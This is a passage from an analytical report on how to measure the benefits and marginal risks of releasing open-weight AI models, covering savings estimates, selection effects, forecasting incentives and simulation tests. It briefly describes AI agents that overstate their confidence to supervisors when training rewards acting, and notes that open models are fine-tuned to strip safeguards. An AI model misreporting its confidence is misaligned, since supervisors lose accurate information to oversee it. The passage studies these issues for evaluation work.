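| Competition from open weights "drives down costs, and distributes the benefits of AI broadly across our economy" (letter) | The whole US economy | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security" (letter) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Relying only on closed models |
| Open-source AI is "boosting productivity, entrepreneurship, and economic growth" (Meta) | The economy | Not stated | Already happening | Not stated |

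Meta states that nearly nine in ten organisations that adopt AI use some open-source technology in their AI infrastructure. This figure measures use rather than benefit, and its wording could cover a company that runs a closed model with open-source software.

Readers may not expect forecasts in an advocacy letter like this, but its signatories want policymakers to act on its claims, and nobody could later show that any of those claims was wrong. The claim about safety is qualified with "may", so it could not be proved wrong even if openness turned out to make no difference.

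### Downloads and use

Meta's message cites 1.2 billion downloads of its Llama models. Neither this figure nor the 3 million monthly downloads of OpenAI's larger open-weight model shows what anyone did with the files. The number of derivative models, which are modified versions that people publish, is a little more informative because making one takes some work. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that Hugging Face hosts more than 200,000 text-generation models, many of them presumably modified versions of others. But Casper and colleagues note that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, so some derivatives should be counted as harms.

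Surveys of companies have a similar weakness. *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy* (Nagle, 2025) summarises a report by the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, and discloses that Meta commissioned the project. A copy of the post on the website of PyTorch, an open-source AI software project, puts the share of companies actively using open models at about 63%. This figure doesn't show whether those companies saved money or did better work than they would have with a closed model.

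Cost savings, new firms, published findings and repaired security flaws are closer to actual benefits than measures of activity are, but they still need careful definition. For example, if a model flags a thousand possible flaws in a program, the number of flags measures activity, and the benefit comes when someone confirms a flaw and fixes it.

Scientific papers offer a way to check how far downloads translate into use. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched the text of 21 million articles and identified 157,446 that used a language model as a research tool or studied one. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI's open-weight models appeared in 105 of the 16,125 papers that used a single family of models (0.7%) and in 1,868 of the 29,000 that used several families, often to compare them (6.4%). OpenAI had published these models less than a year earlier, so their share may still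 grow.

Dunivin also found that 44% of the single-family papers in 2026 used an open-weight family. Chinese models made up about 60% of that open-weight use, while the share of papers using Llama fell from 12.0% in 2025 to 8.6%. These figures would support a forecast that open weights would spread through science, but they give little support to the claim, also made by the letter's signatories, that open weights can extend American technological leadership. Dunivin cautions against reading the increase as a general turn towards open science, since cost, language and location also affect which models researchers choose.

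### How much money open models save

The most detailed estimate of savings comes from *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025), which uses data from OpenRouter, a service that lets customers send requests to many different models. Customers pay by the token, a piece of text roughly the length of a word. From May to September 2025, closed models processed about 80% of the tokens, although they cost $1.86 per million on average, compared with $0.23 for open models. Open models scored about 90% as well as closed models on a test of graduate-level science.

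For each week of the summer, Nagle and Yue looked for closed models that had an open rival with both a higher test score and a lower price. For example, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba outscored OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science and programming tests at about a tenth of the price, yet customers used GPT-4.1 far more. They then calculated what customers would have saved by switching to these rivals. The median saving was 70.6% of spending. Applying that percentage to an estimated market of $35.1 billion in 2025 gives savings of $24.8 billion a year.

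The $24.8 billion is money that customers could have saved but did not, so citing it as the value that open models deliver is a mistake. To estimate what open models were already saving customers, Nagle and Yue calculated the extra amount that users of open models would have paid for the cheapest closed model of at least equal quality. They put it at between $350 million and $1.23 billion a year, which is 20 to 70 times smaller than the $24.8 billion.

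The $24.8 billion estimate of possible savings relies on data from OpenRouter, which handles only about 1% of the market and whose customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy. Other estimates of the market's size, combined with different rules for choosing the rival, give savings from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion. Customers may have had good reasons to stay with closed models, such as reliability, existing contracts or distrust of foreign developers, and Nagle and Yue could not separate these reasons from ignorance or habit. MIT Sloan describes the switch as saving the global AI economy about $25 billion, but much of that sum would be income lost by the companies that sell closed models.

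Price per token also leaves out other costs. A company that uses open weights may still have to pay for computing, engineering, maintenance and testing. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on the economics of finding software flaws, recommends comparing the total cost of reaching a fixed level of quality. The comparison also depends on the task. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), open models offer the best value at low and middle prices, but closed models mostly lead in accuracy.

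The split in use between open and closed models can shift quickly. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that the four leading US laboratories' closed models handled 23% of OpenRouter's traffic by July 2026. The 2025 figure of 80% covered all closed models, so the two shares are not directly comparable. Still, repeating Nagle and Yue's calculation would probably show that customers now get more of the savings.

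Some larger figures come from analogies with related fields. *Beyond the Binary* acknowledges that few studies have measured the economic effect of open-weight models, and infers possible benefits from these fields. One study it cites put the value of open science to the EU at €65–95 billion a year, and another estimated that open-source software would add about 2.2% to national incomes in the long run. These figures don't measure what publishing a model's weights would add, and open-source software is more open than most open-weight models, whose training code stays private.

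### Whether open weights speed up research

Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, tested this with the first LLaMA model, which Meta made available to researchers in February 2023. He used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one group with the change in another. The first group was about 6,400 people who had worked on code for language-model papers, and the second was about 4,800 contributors to popular software projects unrelated to AI. He measured their weekly activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share and edit code. The first group's activity rose by 40–140% after the release, depending on the method and the period.

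The comparison group makes this much stronger evidence than a download count, but Habibi is cautious about what it shows. He had no data on which researchers used LLaMA, and the activity of the group he studied was already rising somewhat faster than the comparison group's before the release. Interest in language models was also growing quickly that spring, and OpenAI released GPT-4 less than three weeks after LLaMA. The increase was smaller but still significant when he counted only activity from before GPT-4 came out. GitHub activity is also only a stand-in for research, since someone who makes twice as many edits has not necessarily discovered twice as much.

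Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* that 78% of the large reusable AI models adopted across the sciences since 2019 were open. Scientists customised open models in 40% of cases and closed ones in 18%, which suggests that the freedom to modify a model matters to them. However, vision models accounted for 62% of all use, so the 78% figure is weak evidence about language models. From 2020 to 2023, use of closed models grew by 423% a year, compared with 24% for open ones, though presumably from a small base.

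Papers that used larger models tended to appear in more influential journals. If size itself improves research, scientists who choose small open models may be limiting the quality of their work. But the pattern may exist because well-funded teams can afford both larger models and better research.

### Turning a claim into a measure

Casper and colleagues write that the release of DeepSeek's R1 enabled independent safety research on a model close to the leading ones. A supporter might generalise this to the claim that open weights speed up safety research. To test that claim, someone could separate findings that require the weights, such as whether safeguards survive retraining, from those researchers can make through a hosted service, such as whether certain prompts get past a refusal.

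Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a leading model in January 2027. An evaluator could count the findings published in 2027 and 2028 that a different team reproduces by the end of 2029, and compare that with the number from 2025 and 2026 reproduced by the end of 2027. Both periods then allow one extra year for reproduction. A supporter could predict that the number of reproduced findings that require the weights will grow at least 20 percentage points more than the number that don't. The table shows three invented results.

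| Reproduced findings | 2025–26 | 2027–28, claim holds | 2027–28, little effect | 2027–28, researchers switch topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requiring the weights | 100 | 180 | 155 | 160 |
| Possible without them | 100 | 150 | 150 | 140 |
| Difference in growth | | 30 points | 5 points | 20 points |
| Total | 200 | 330 | 305 | 300 |

A difference of 5 points would count against the claim. The last column would pass the 20-point test, but only because researchers had moved from one kind of work to the other. If the earlier trend implied a total of 300, there would be no more safety research than expected, so the test should also require a total clearly above the trend. Other developers will probably publish weights during the same years, so the result would be better evidence about open weights in general than about one model.

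The two-year window suits AI research better than other fields. Trišović and colleagues found that the models scientists use are typically three or more years old when a paper appears, and about six years old in physics. Counting citations would be a poor way to measure model use, because it had overestimated that use by 160% over the previous five years.

### Whether harms face a stricter test than benefits

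Critics of open release can argue that its supporters demand proof of harm while taking the benefits for granted. The letter that Microsoft published gives some support to this criticism. Its signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" but don't demonstrate the benefits. If the signatories held benefits to the same standard, they could cite the $350 million to $1.23 billion that open models are estimated to save customers already, but not the $24.8 billion.

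The charge is less fair to Kapoor and colleagues. They judged seven studies of misuse against a framework for marginal risk and found six incomplete, but did not grade the evidence for benefits in the same way. However, they said the benefits were poorly documented and asked competition regulators to measure them. They also accepted, based on documented incidents and without a controlled trial, that open image generators add considerably to the harm from fake sexual images of real people.

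Claims of benefit and claims of harm should both be tested against what people could have done without the released model. The Stanford summary criticises a 2023 study of biological weapons for not comparing what people could learn from an open model with what they could find on the internet. Citing 3 million downloads as a benefit has the same fault, because many of those users might otherwise have chosen another model that served them equally well.

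Supporters can reply that diffuse benefits are real even though they are hard to count. If a clinic uses an open model to sort its records without sending them to another company, probably nobody will write a report about it. Nagle and Yue left out the knowledge that spreads when people study and build on open models, which they think could be worth more than the savings they measured. These omissions are a good reason to expect the true benefit to exceed the counted one. But harms are probably undercounted too, since most fraud victims don't complain to the authorities. When effects are hard to count, a wide range around an estimate is justified, but the difficulty isn't evidence for any particular figure within that range.

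There is also a case for requiring more evidence of safety than of benefit. A developer can't recall a dangerous model after publishing it, but one who delays a release unnecessarily can still publish later, having lost the benefits in between. This difference matters most where the possible harm is very large. An argument against the stricter standard is that the people who lose out from a delay may never know what they missed, so they are unlikely to object.

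Benefit estimates can help settle how much evidence is enough, because they put a figure on the cost of waiting. By the earlier inequality, waiting is worthwhile when p × r × H is greater than C. On Nagle and Yue's figures, losing every open model for six months would cost customers about $175 million to $615 million in direct savings. If waiting prevents a fifth of the harm, the expected harm, p × H, would have to exceed roughly $0.9 billion to $3.1 billion to justify it. Delaying a single new model would cost much less, since people could keep using the existing ones. If the uncounted benefits are worth ten times the direct savings, these thresholds would be 11 times as high, but according to Nagle and Yue nobody has yet measured those benefits.

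## Estimating what would have happened without the release

To judge whether delaying a release is worthwhile, a developer needs to know how much of the feared harm would happen anyway. A criminal who can't download one model to write scam emails may use another, or write them himself. Outside a simulation, nobody can observe the same world both with and without a release, so researchers have to infer the other outcome from something similar, such as another country, another model or an earlier year.

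### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues propose estimating marginal risk separately for each kind of misuse, in six steps adapted from computer security. An analyst names the misuse and the people likely to commit it, then describes how much of it happens without open-weight models and what defences exist. Next, the analyst estimates the added risk from open-weight models and how easily people could defend against it. Finally, the analyst states the uncertainties and assumptions behind the estimate.

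This table condenses two cases that they worked through in February 2024.

| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Altered sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of acquaintances or public figures |
| Existing risk | Attackers have long used automated tools | People have long used Photoshop, and made over 100,000 images with one Telegram bot |
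| Existing defences | Layered security and rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms remove known images, but the software runs on ordinary devices |
| Marginal risk | Low, with no known case of attackers succeeding with an open model | Considerable, because non-experts can make images of a specific person |
| Ease of defence | Defenders can use the same models and have better access to their own systems | Hard, though platforms can act against models tailored for this purpose |
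| Main assumption | Better models will not dramatically favour attackers | Misuse of published models will continue even if later ones have good safeguards |

The finding about software flaws depends heavily on its assumption. The state-sponsored attack that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 used a hosted model, so it shows that models have become more useful to attackers, but not how much more published weights would help them.

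Kapoor and colleagues applied their steps to seven published studies of misuse and judged six incomplete. Most of those six did not make a clear comparison with the risk that already existed. The researchers argue that these studies alone can't show that open models have increased the risk to society, though they don't call the studies wrong.

The estimated effect of a release also depends on the baseline. Suppose fraudsters would commit 1,000 frauds a year with search engines alone, 1,300 if they also had hosted models, and 1,350 once a new open-weight model is available. The new model adds 50 frauds a year, but the total is 350 higher than it would be without any language models. A critic could cite 350 and the developer 50, and both figures would be accurate. Kapoor and colleagues allow for several baselines, including a restricted release of the same model. They warn against assuming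 that a restricted release is safe, because people also get around the safeguards on hosted models.

The framework is an incomplete guide to release decisions because it has no method for weighing risks against benefits and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

### Small increases that add up

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that estimating a release's effect on risk is complex and depends on context, and NTIA also considered marginal risk hard to quantify. Bengio and colleagues add that even if the marginal risk of each release seems acceptable, small increases can accumulate into a large total over successive releases.

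Suppose developers release 20 models one after another, and each raises the yearly number of frauds by 5% over the level just before its release. After the twentieth release, the yearly number is 1.05²⁰ times the original, or about 2.65 times. A developer who predicted before each release that the next model would add no more than 5% would have been right all 20 times.

An evaluator can catch this by also comparing each year with a fixed starting date. However, that comparison measures the effect of the whole series, and no single developer is responsible for all of it.

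### The models that developers hold back

Developers also affect the record by choosing which models to release. Suppose they train 100 models, of which 80 have a 1% chance of serious harm if released and 20 have a 20% chance. Tests identify the 20 riskier models, and the developers hold them back. On average, serious harm will follow 1% of releases. If the developers had released all 100, the expected rate would have been (80 × 1% + 20 × 20%)/100 = 4.8%.

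The 80 releases have about a 45% chance of causing no serious harm. If they cause none, a commentator might cite them as proof that the warnings were exaggerated. If the developers had released all 100 models, the chance of no serious harm would have been only about one in 200.

The record of released models also can't show which of two forecasters is better if they disagree only about models that stayed private. Suppose developers release only the 80 safer models out of 100. One forecaster correctly gives each of those 80 a 1% chance of causing harm if released and each of the other 20 a 20% chance, while a second gives all 100 a 1% chance. Both get the same score, because the forecasts for the 20 private models are never scored.

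Analysts can correct for this kind of selection only under certain conditions. *When are time series predictions causal?* (2026) gives conditions under which the difference between two predictions equals the effect of an action. Roughly, the simplest is that the action is chosen at random. A looser condition lets the choice depend on recorded information, such as test results, as long as nothing else that influences the outcome also affects the choice. An analyst could then compare released and withheld models with the same test results.

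In the example, even this is impossible, because developers released every model that tested well and none that tested badly. If a less cautious company released a few risky models, that would provide some evidence. But its models might also differ in other ways, such as having weaker safeguards.

### Scores that reward the wrong answer

Even if developers release some models of each kind, a forecaster can score well without answering the causal question. In the invented company described earlier, misuse followed 10% of open-weight releases and 25% of hosted ones, although the form of release had no effect. If the company chose the form of release by tossing a coin for each model, both groups would contain the same mix of models, and misuse would follow 17.5% of each. The company needs that figure for its decision. But as long as the company chooses the form of release itself, a forecaster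 who gives 17.5% for both groups will score worse than one who gives 10% and 25%, by 0.075², or about 0.006 per model.

A different problem arises when forecasters know that the decision-maker will act on their forecasts. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) give the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. The current forecast gives solar a two-in-three chance of making a profit and wind a two-in-five chance. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one in three. The company rewards experts for improving on the current forecast, but only for the option it chooses.

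If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she has no correction to make to the wind forecast. If she falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and rewards her for correcting the solar forecast.

The same could happen with a release. Suppose the current forecast gives a 5% chance of serious harm if a developer publishes a model's weights, and the developer will publish only if the forecast stays below 10%. A critic believes the chance is 30%. If she says so, the developer holds the model back and her forecast is never scored. If she says 9%, the developer publishes, and she can expect her squared error to be lower than the current forecast's by 0.25² − 0.21² = 0.0184. Most critics would not understate the risk, because they care about the harm, but the scoring system rewards it.

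The distortion can also favour caution. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a forecaster who falsely predicts a terrible jam on a road where traffic is hard to predict. Drivers switch to a road where traffic is easier to predict, so the forecaster scores well and the false prediction is never tested. Misuse of a withheld model is very easy to predict, because outsiders don't have the model. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of harm from a release is 8%, and the developer scores her only on the option it chooses. She expects a Brier score of about 0.074 if the developer publishes and nearly 0, which is better, if it doesn't. She would therefore expect a better score from saying 11% if that led the developer to withhold the model.

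### Randomising the decision

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, shows how to restore forecasters' incentive to be honest. The decision-maker gives every option some chance, picks one at random according to those chances, and divides the forecaster's score by the chance of the option picked. If the chance of release is d and a forecaster would expect an undivided score of s after a release, her expected score from that forecast is d × (s/d) = s. Since d cancels out, she gains nothing by influencing the chance of release.

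This table shows the method applied to the critic, assuming the developer has a 10% chance of releasing the model when the critic reports 30% and a 90% chance when the critic reports 9%.

| Critic's report | Chance of release | Score multiplied by | Expected gain if released, before multiplying | Overall expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (honest) | 10% | 10 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 9% | 90% | 1.11 | 0.0184 | 0.0184 |

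An honest forecaster now earns more than three times as much. Chen and colleagues also prove that if the decision-maker rules out any option completely, no scoring rule can guarantee that honesty is the forecaster's single best strategy. The decision-maker can instead give an option a very small chance, but this is expensive. At a 1% chance, each score is multiplied by 100, and the maximum payment rises without limit as the chance approaches zero.

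*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) adapts the method to a market in which people trade contracts. A contract that would normally pay $1 pays $10 if the decision-maker picks an option that had a 10% chance of being picked. Traders don't need to know the exact chances, but they have to trust that every option has some chance.

That trust would require a developer to occasionally release a model it expects to be dangerous. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) describes the general problem that the decision-maker sometimes has to choose an option that forecasters consider worse. In the example of 100 models, if each of the 20 risky ones had a 10% chance of release, developers would be accepting about two risky releases and 0.4 serious incidents on average to keep forecasters honest.

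Developers have good reasons not to decide at random whether to publish a model's weights. They can't recall published weights, so they couldn't stop a randomized trial the way a doctor can stop a medical trial when patients do badly. The people at risk couldn't decline to take part. The trial would also need far more models than any company trains. It would take roughly 300 models in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 4.8% rate of harm from a 1% rate.

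Two alternatives avoid the lottery. Chen and colleagues show that a decision-maker can ask a single expert to recommend an option and pay the expert in a way that makes the best recommendation the most profitable. The developer then learns whether the expert would release the model, but gets no scorable probability of harm for the option it rejects. In the second alternative, the proxy method, experts are scored on their forecasts of something that can be observed whatever the developer decides. Active Site's laboratory trial could serve as a proxy, since it would produce a result even if the developer never released the model. How much the score matters would then depend on how closely laboratory success tracks real harm.

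### Warnings that change the outcome

Some forecasts alter the events they describe. In a simplified Covid-19 example from Boeken and colleagues, officials impose social distancing if forecasters put the chance of many cases above 50%, and few cases follow. Otherwise officials do nothing, and many cases follow. Any single probability the forecasters publish will therefore be wrong.

A warning about an AI model can prevent the harm it predicts. Suppose a critic gives a 70% chance that a release will cause a wave of bank fraud. Banks respond by adding checks, and the wave doesn't happen. The critic gets a Brier score of 0.49, where 0 is best, although the warning may have been accurate and useful.

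Boeken and colleagues recommend a separate forecast for each response, such as a 70% chance of fraud if banks do nothing and 10% if they add checks. If banks add checks and the fraud does not occur, the 10% forecast scores 0.01 and the 70% forecast is not scored. This works fully only if the warning affects the outcome solely through the banks' response. If the warning also makes customers more suspicious, the chance of fraud may fall below 10% for a reason the forecast left out.

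Separate forecasts also make it harder to excuse a failed prediction. After any release where the predicted harm doesn't occur, a critic can claim that the warning prevented it. If the critic named the response in advance, someone can find out whether banks added the checks. If they did not, the 70% forecast counts against the critic.

Another option is to forecast over a period too short for anyone to respond. Boeken and colleagues cite researchers who did this for Covid-19. This works poorly for release forecasts because the median delay in the incident databases is 117 days, so many cases would appear only after the period had ended.

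A warning can also help bring about what it predicts. Criminals can learn which model to try from an announcement that it writes excellent phishing emails. Similarly, Clark suspected that OpenAI's slow release of GPT-2 provoked some of the copying.

### Forecasters who care about the decision

Many people who forecast the effects of a release would gain or lose from the decision itself. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes a hypothetical mayor who asks the local weather forecaster whether to hold a ceremony in the park or a banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback.

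The incentive for accuracy can be weak. Suppose the mayor books the hall if the chance of rain is above 40%, and pays the forecaster $100 × (1 − Brier score). A forecaster who believes 30% but says 41% loses only 0.11² × $100 = $1.21 on average, so any larger kickback makes the lie worthwhile. The temptation is greatest when the honest forecast is just on the wrong side of the threshold, because a small lie is enough to change the decision.

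Boutilier proposes paying the forecaster an amount that offsets their interest in the decision, so that only accuracy affects their total payoff. The decision-maker has to know how large that interest is. A decision-maker with only a rough estimate can limit how far the forecaster will stray from the truth but can't guarantee honesty. Boutilier also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the outcome, which holds for forecasts of rain but not for forecasts of harm from a release.

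A developer forecasting the effects of its own model may have a large share of its future revenue at stake, and a reward for accuracy seems very unlikely to offset that. Critics can have stakes too, such as a reputation for having warned early or a competing product.

Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, analyse a similar conflict in AI agents that have to report their confidence before a supervisor lets them act. If training rewards an agent for acting as well as for accuracy, the agent does best by overstating its confidence. In a simple case, the agent's reward for reporting r when its true chance of success is p is

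−C(r − p)² + A × r,

where C is the weight on accuracy and A the weight on acting. The reward is highest at r = p + A/(2C). If A is a fifth of C, an agent that is 80% sure will report 90%.

Lovén and colleagues also show that the number of cases needed to detect an overstatement scales with the inverse square of its size, so detecting one half as large takes about four times as many cases. By analogy, a regulator who approved releases based on developers' stated confidence would see too few releases to detect anything but gross exaggeration. One of their remedies is to separate roles, which for a release would mean getting the forecast from someone who gains nothing from the decision.

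### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

Because developers don't randomise their releases, researchers look for natural experiments, events that change some people's access to a model for reasons unrelated to the outcome. In spring 2023, ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy because of privacy concerns but stayed available in other European countries. Italian programmers lost access for a reason unrelated to their work, so researchers could use programmers elsewhere to estimate what the Italians would have produced if they had kept access.

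*Beyond Code* (2025) uses difference-in-differences, the method that Habibi applied to LLaMA, and estimates that programmers' productivity in Italy fell by 8.7% in the first week of the ChatGPT ban. The estimate covers only that week because many Italians searched for virtual private networks (VPNs), which let people appear to be in another country and so keep using ChatGPT.

The estimated effect is too small because some programmers got around the ban. If 30% of the programmers who relied on ChatGPT did so and lost nothing, an 8.7% average fall would mean that the other 70% had lost about 8.7/0.7 = 12.4%. This calculation assumes that both groups relied on ChatGPT equally. Nobody knows what share of these programmers got around the ban, because the search data cover all internet users in Italy.

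*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) examines circumvention more directly, using a synthetic control method to estimate from other countries' data what would have happened in Italy without the ban. Programmers' output recovered fairly quickly after the ban began. The number of Italians using Tor bridges, unlisted entry points to the Tor network that help people avoid blocks, rose significantly on the first working day of the ban and stayed high. The recovery may therefore partly reflect people regaining access to ChatGPT and partly people learning to manage without it.

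GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant powered by OpenAI's technology, stayed available throughout, so *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) treats its results as the effect of losing ChatGPT, not of losing every AI coding tool. This is close to the question that matters for a release, which is how much difference one model makes when others are already available.

The ban is a limited guide to the effects of releasing a model. People who lose a tool they have built into their work may be worse off than if they had never had it. The studies also measured programmers' output, so even precise estimates from them would not show how a release affects fraud.

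### Why published weights leave no comparison group

The Italian studies were possible because a hosted service can be available in one country and blocked in another. When a developer publishes weights, people almost everywhere can download them on the same day, and a government that blocked the download page could not keep out copies from elsewhere.

A model can also cause harm in countries where it is unavailable. Suppose a country blocked all access to a model, but fraudsters abroad used it to target people in that country and its neighbours equally. Fraud would rise by the same amount in all of them, and comparing the countries would suggest that the model had no effect.

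Researchers can still compare people whom a release affects more with people whom it affects less. A model may write fluent Spanish but poor Finnish, so a rise in Spanish phishing emails with no rise in Finnish ones would be some evidence that the model contributed. Habibi's comparison of language-model researchers with other programmers used the same idea. But other models may also be better at Spanish than at Finnish, so researchers would struggle to separate the effect of one release from the effects of the many others around the same time.

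### Staggered access and different safeguards

Developers have more control over hosted models than over published weights. A company could open a model to a randomly chosen half of its customers in January and to the rest in April, then compare misuse between the two groups over those three months. This is much safer than randomising the publication of weights because the company can stop at any time and has usage logs for both groups.

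Developers tend to give early access to the customers they trust most. A low rate of misuse among the organisations that OpenAI approved for GPT-Rosalind-6, for example, would be weak evidence of how the public would behave. GPT-2's staged release in 2019 was also a poor experiment, because each stage made a larger model available to everyone and left no similar group without it for comparison.

Comparing different safeguards on the same model can be more informative, as with the test results for GPT-Rosalind-6 and GPT-6 Astra. A difference in real-world misuse between the two would be harder to interpret because they have different users. OpenAI could solve this by randomly assigning stricter or looser safeguards to similar accounts, though it would have to exclude topics where one bad answer could be catastrophic.

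Even a well-designed comparison of hosted models can't fully show the effects of releasing open weights. Loosening a hosted model's safeguards shows what users do when it refuses less, but those users know the company can see their requests and close their accounts. People running downloaded weights face neither constraint and might misuse the model more.

### How many months a release brings forward

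It is often easier to estimate how much sooner a release makes a capability widely available than to estimate everything that would have happened without the release. If other developers will soon publish an equally capable model, the release mainly brings forward the date when everyone has that capability. The added harm is then roughly the extra harm per month multiplied by the number of months until an equivalent model would have appeared anyway.

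m depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. In 2024, NTIA cited estimates ranging from six months to a year and a half. Suppose a company published the weights of a leading closed model, and this led to 50 additional frauds a month. With those lags, the release would have added 300 to 900 frauds. Counting five years of fraud, as if no other developer would have released a similar model, would give 3,000. For a model that only matches existing open-weight models, m would be close to zero.

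A release can do harm even if it makes the weights public only slightly earlier than they would have been. If having the weights public raised the yearly chance of an epidemic by one percentage point, publishing them six to 18 months earlier would add about 0.5 to 1.5 points, a large increase for such a disaster. Defenders would also have that much less time to prepare.

Forecasts of whether and when others will publish a comparable model, like the 2019 predictions about copying GPT-2, are easier to score than forecasts of harm. Forecasters can be asked, for example, whether anyone else will publish weights that reach a given score on a named test by a given date. If the developer withholds its model, observers can see how long others take to catch up. Once the developer publishes, competitors may build on its weights or abandon their own projects, so observers can no longer use the date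 of the next comparable model to tell when one would have appeared without the release.

The time before someone else would have released a similar model also depends on what developers believe about one another. Suppose three companies have equally capable models, and each expects another to publish within six months. Each can correctly say that its own release would bring the capability forward by at most six months, and all three may publish for that reason. If everyone else would have needed two years to catch up, the three releases together bring the capability forward by two years.

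## Scoring forecasts that the real world cannot resolve

Ordinary scoring rules compare a forecast with the outcome, so they cannot be used when nobody can observe the outcome. Researchers have instead tried scoring forecasts against outcomes in a simulated world, which they can copy, change in one respect and run again. They have also tried scoring forecasts against the judgments of other forecasters.

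### Testing counterfactual forecasts in games

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which ran the US tournaments that identified superforecasters, later set up a programme, FOCUS, to study counterfactual forecasts. Intelligence analysts make such forecasts whenever they review a failure and conclude that a different method would have prevented it. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* notes that little research had measured whether these conclusions were accurate.

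Since nobody can re-run history, IARPA had hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations, including Civilization 5, a strategy game about rival nations. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who took part in the programme, explains the choice in *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*. Like the real world, the game is complex and partly random, and early events shape later ones, but organisers can check what would have happened if a player had acted differently. Teams predicted, for example, whether the Incas and the Swedes would go to war. They had to be careful about applying their knowledge of real countries because the game has its own logic.

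*A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021) reports one group's results from FOCUS. Participants trained on one of five simulations, including the board game Stratego, and then spent 12 hours over six days working in teams of three. Each team answered 18 questions about three counterfactual scenarios. Members listed at least five causes of the outcome, made a forecast, discussed their disagreements and revised the forecast.

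The researchers then compared ways of combining the members' answers. Including each person's first forecast as well as the final one worked best, reducing the error by 0.0066 compared with an unweighted combination. Giving more weight to people who had been accurate about factual outcomes increased the error by 0.0019. Differences this small could easily be noise, but the second result is a reason not to assume that people who are accurate about what happened are also accurate about what would have happened.

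IARPA's own assessment of FOCUS, which it funded, is that the programme improved analysts' ability to learn from the past. Widmer and colleagues compared ways of combining forecasts, not whether training improved them. In a related project, DARPA, a US defence research agency, had scientists study four simulated societies whose causal workings were hidden from them. *Does big data serve policy?*, written by participants, concludes that the exercise showed the limits of current quantitative social science.

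### One game with two futures

ForecastBench-Sim, which Lee and colleagues published in June 2026, applies the same idea mainly to AI forecasters. It uses Freeciv, a strategy game modelled on the Civilization series. The researchers stop each game at turn 60 and give forecasters only a report with tables, maps and a history of events. Forecasters then answer questions about turns 90 to 270, such as whether one civilisation will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The test covers 11 games, with 4,655 yes-or-no questions and 2,310 that ask for a quantity.

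To test causal forecasts, the researchers copied the saved game at turn 60, made one change and let the copy continue. In one experiment they switched a civilisation's government to a republic, and in another they added 500 gold to its treasury, more than the 455 held by the richest civilisation in their sample report. They scored forecasts against what happened in the changed game. Because they made the change by editing a file, it gives no information about the civilisation's situation, unlike a developer's choice of which models to publish.

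On plain yes-or-no questions about the unchanged games, nine AI models had average Brier scores ranging from 0.220 for GPT-5.1 to 0.313 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. The models had almost no trouble with questions whose answers were in the report, so their errors came mostly from forecasting.

The causal test takes two forecasts from the same model, one that accounts for the change and one that ignores it, and compares them with the outcome in the changed game. All nine models forecast better when they accounted for the change, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

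A model might alter its forecast whenever a question contains an "if", so Lee and colleagues ran a placebo check on a tenth model, Claude Opus 4.5. Its Brier score was 0.169 with no condition, 0.165 with a condition that changed nothing, and 0.360 with the switch to a republic. The researchers conclude that the wording alone doesn't explain the models' response. The check does not show that the model responded well, because 0.360 is much worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%. A model can forecast badly and still improve on its own baseline. If it would have scored 0.40 by ignoring the switch, for example, a score of 0.36 would count as a gain of 0.04.

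Lee and colleagues also tried the task on ten members of the public, who answered 24 questions about quantities in two games. Each person spread their probability over five ranges, and the scoring rule compared the whole spread with the result, with lower scores being better. The pilot showed that people can do the task, but it did not show that they can do it well. Individuals averaged 0.171 and the group's combined forecast scored 0.154, both worse than the 0.152 they would have scored by spreading the probability evenly over the ranges.

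### Whether skill in a game carries over

A developer could use such a test to choose its forecasters. Someone who has repeatedly predicted how changes affect a simulated world, and seen the results, may judge the effects of a release better than someone who has never had feedback on such questions. Simulations can also produce many examples of rare disasters. In a companion analysis that Lee and colleagues cite, a model gave treasuries a 10% chance of falling below certain levels, but at the longest time horizons they fell below those levels about half the time. Detecting a similar error in forecasts about releases could take decades.

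An evaluator can also run a simulation many times from the same starting point, as Lee and colleagues propose for later versions. An event with a 60% chance will usually happen in 50 to 70 of 100 runs. The evaluator could then tell that a forecast of 60% was better than one of 80%, which they can't do reliably from a single run.

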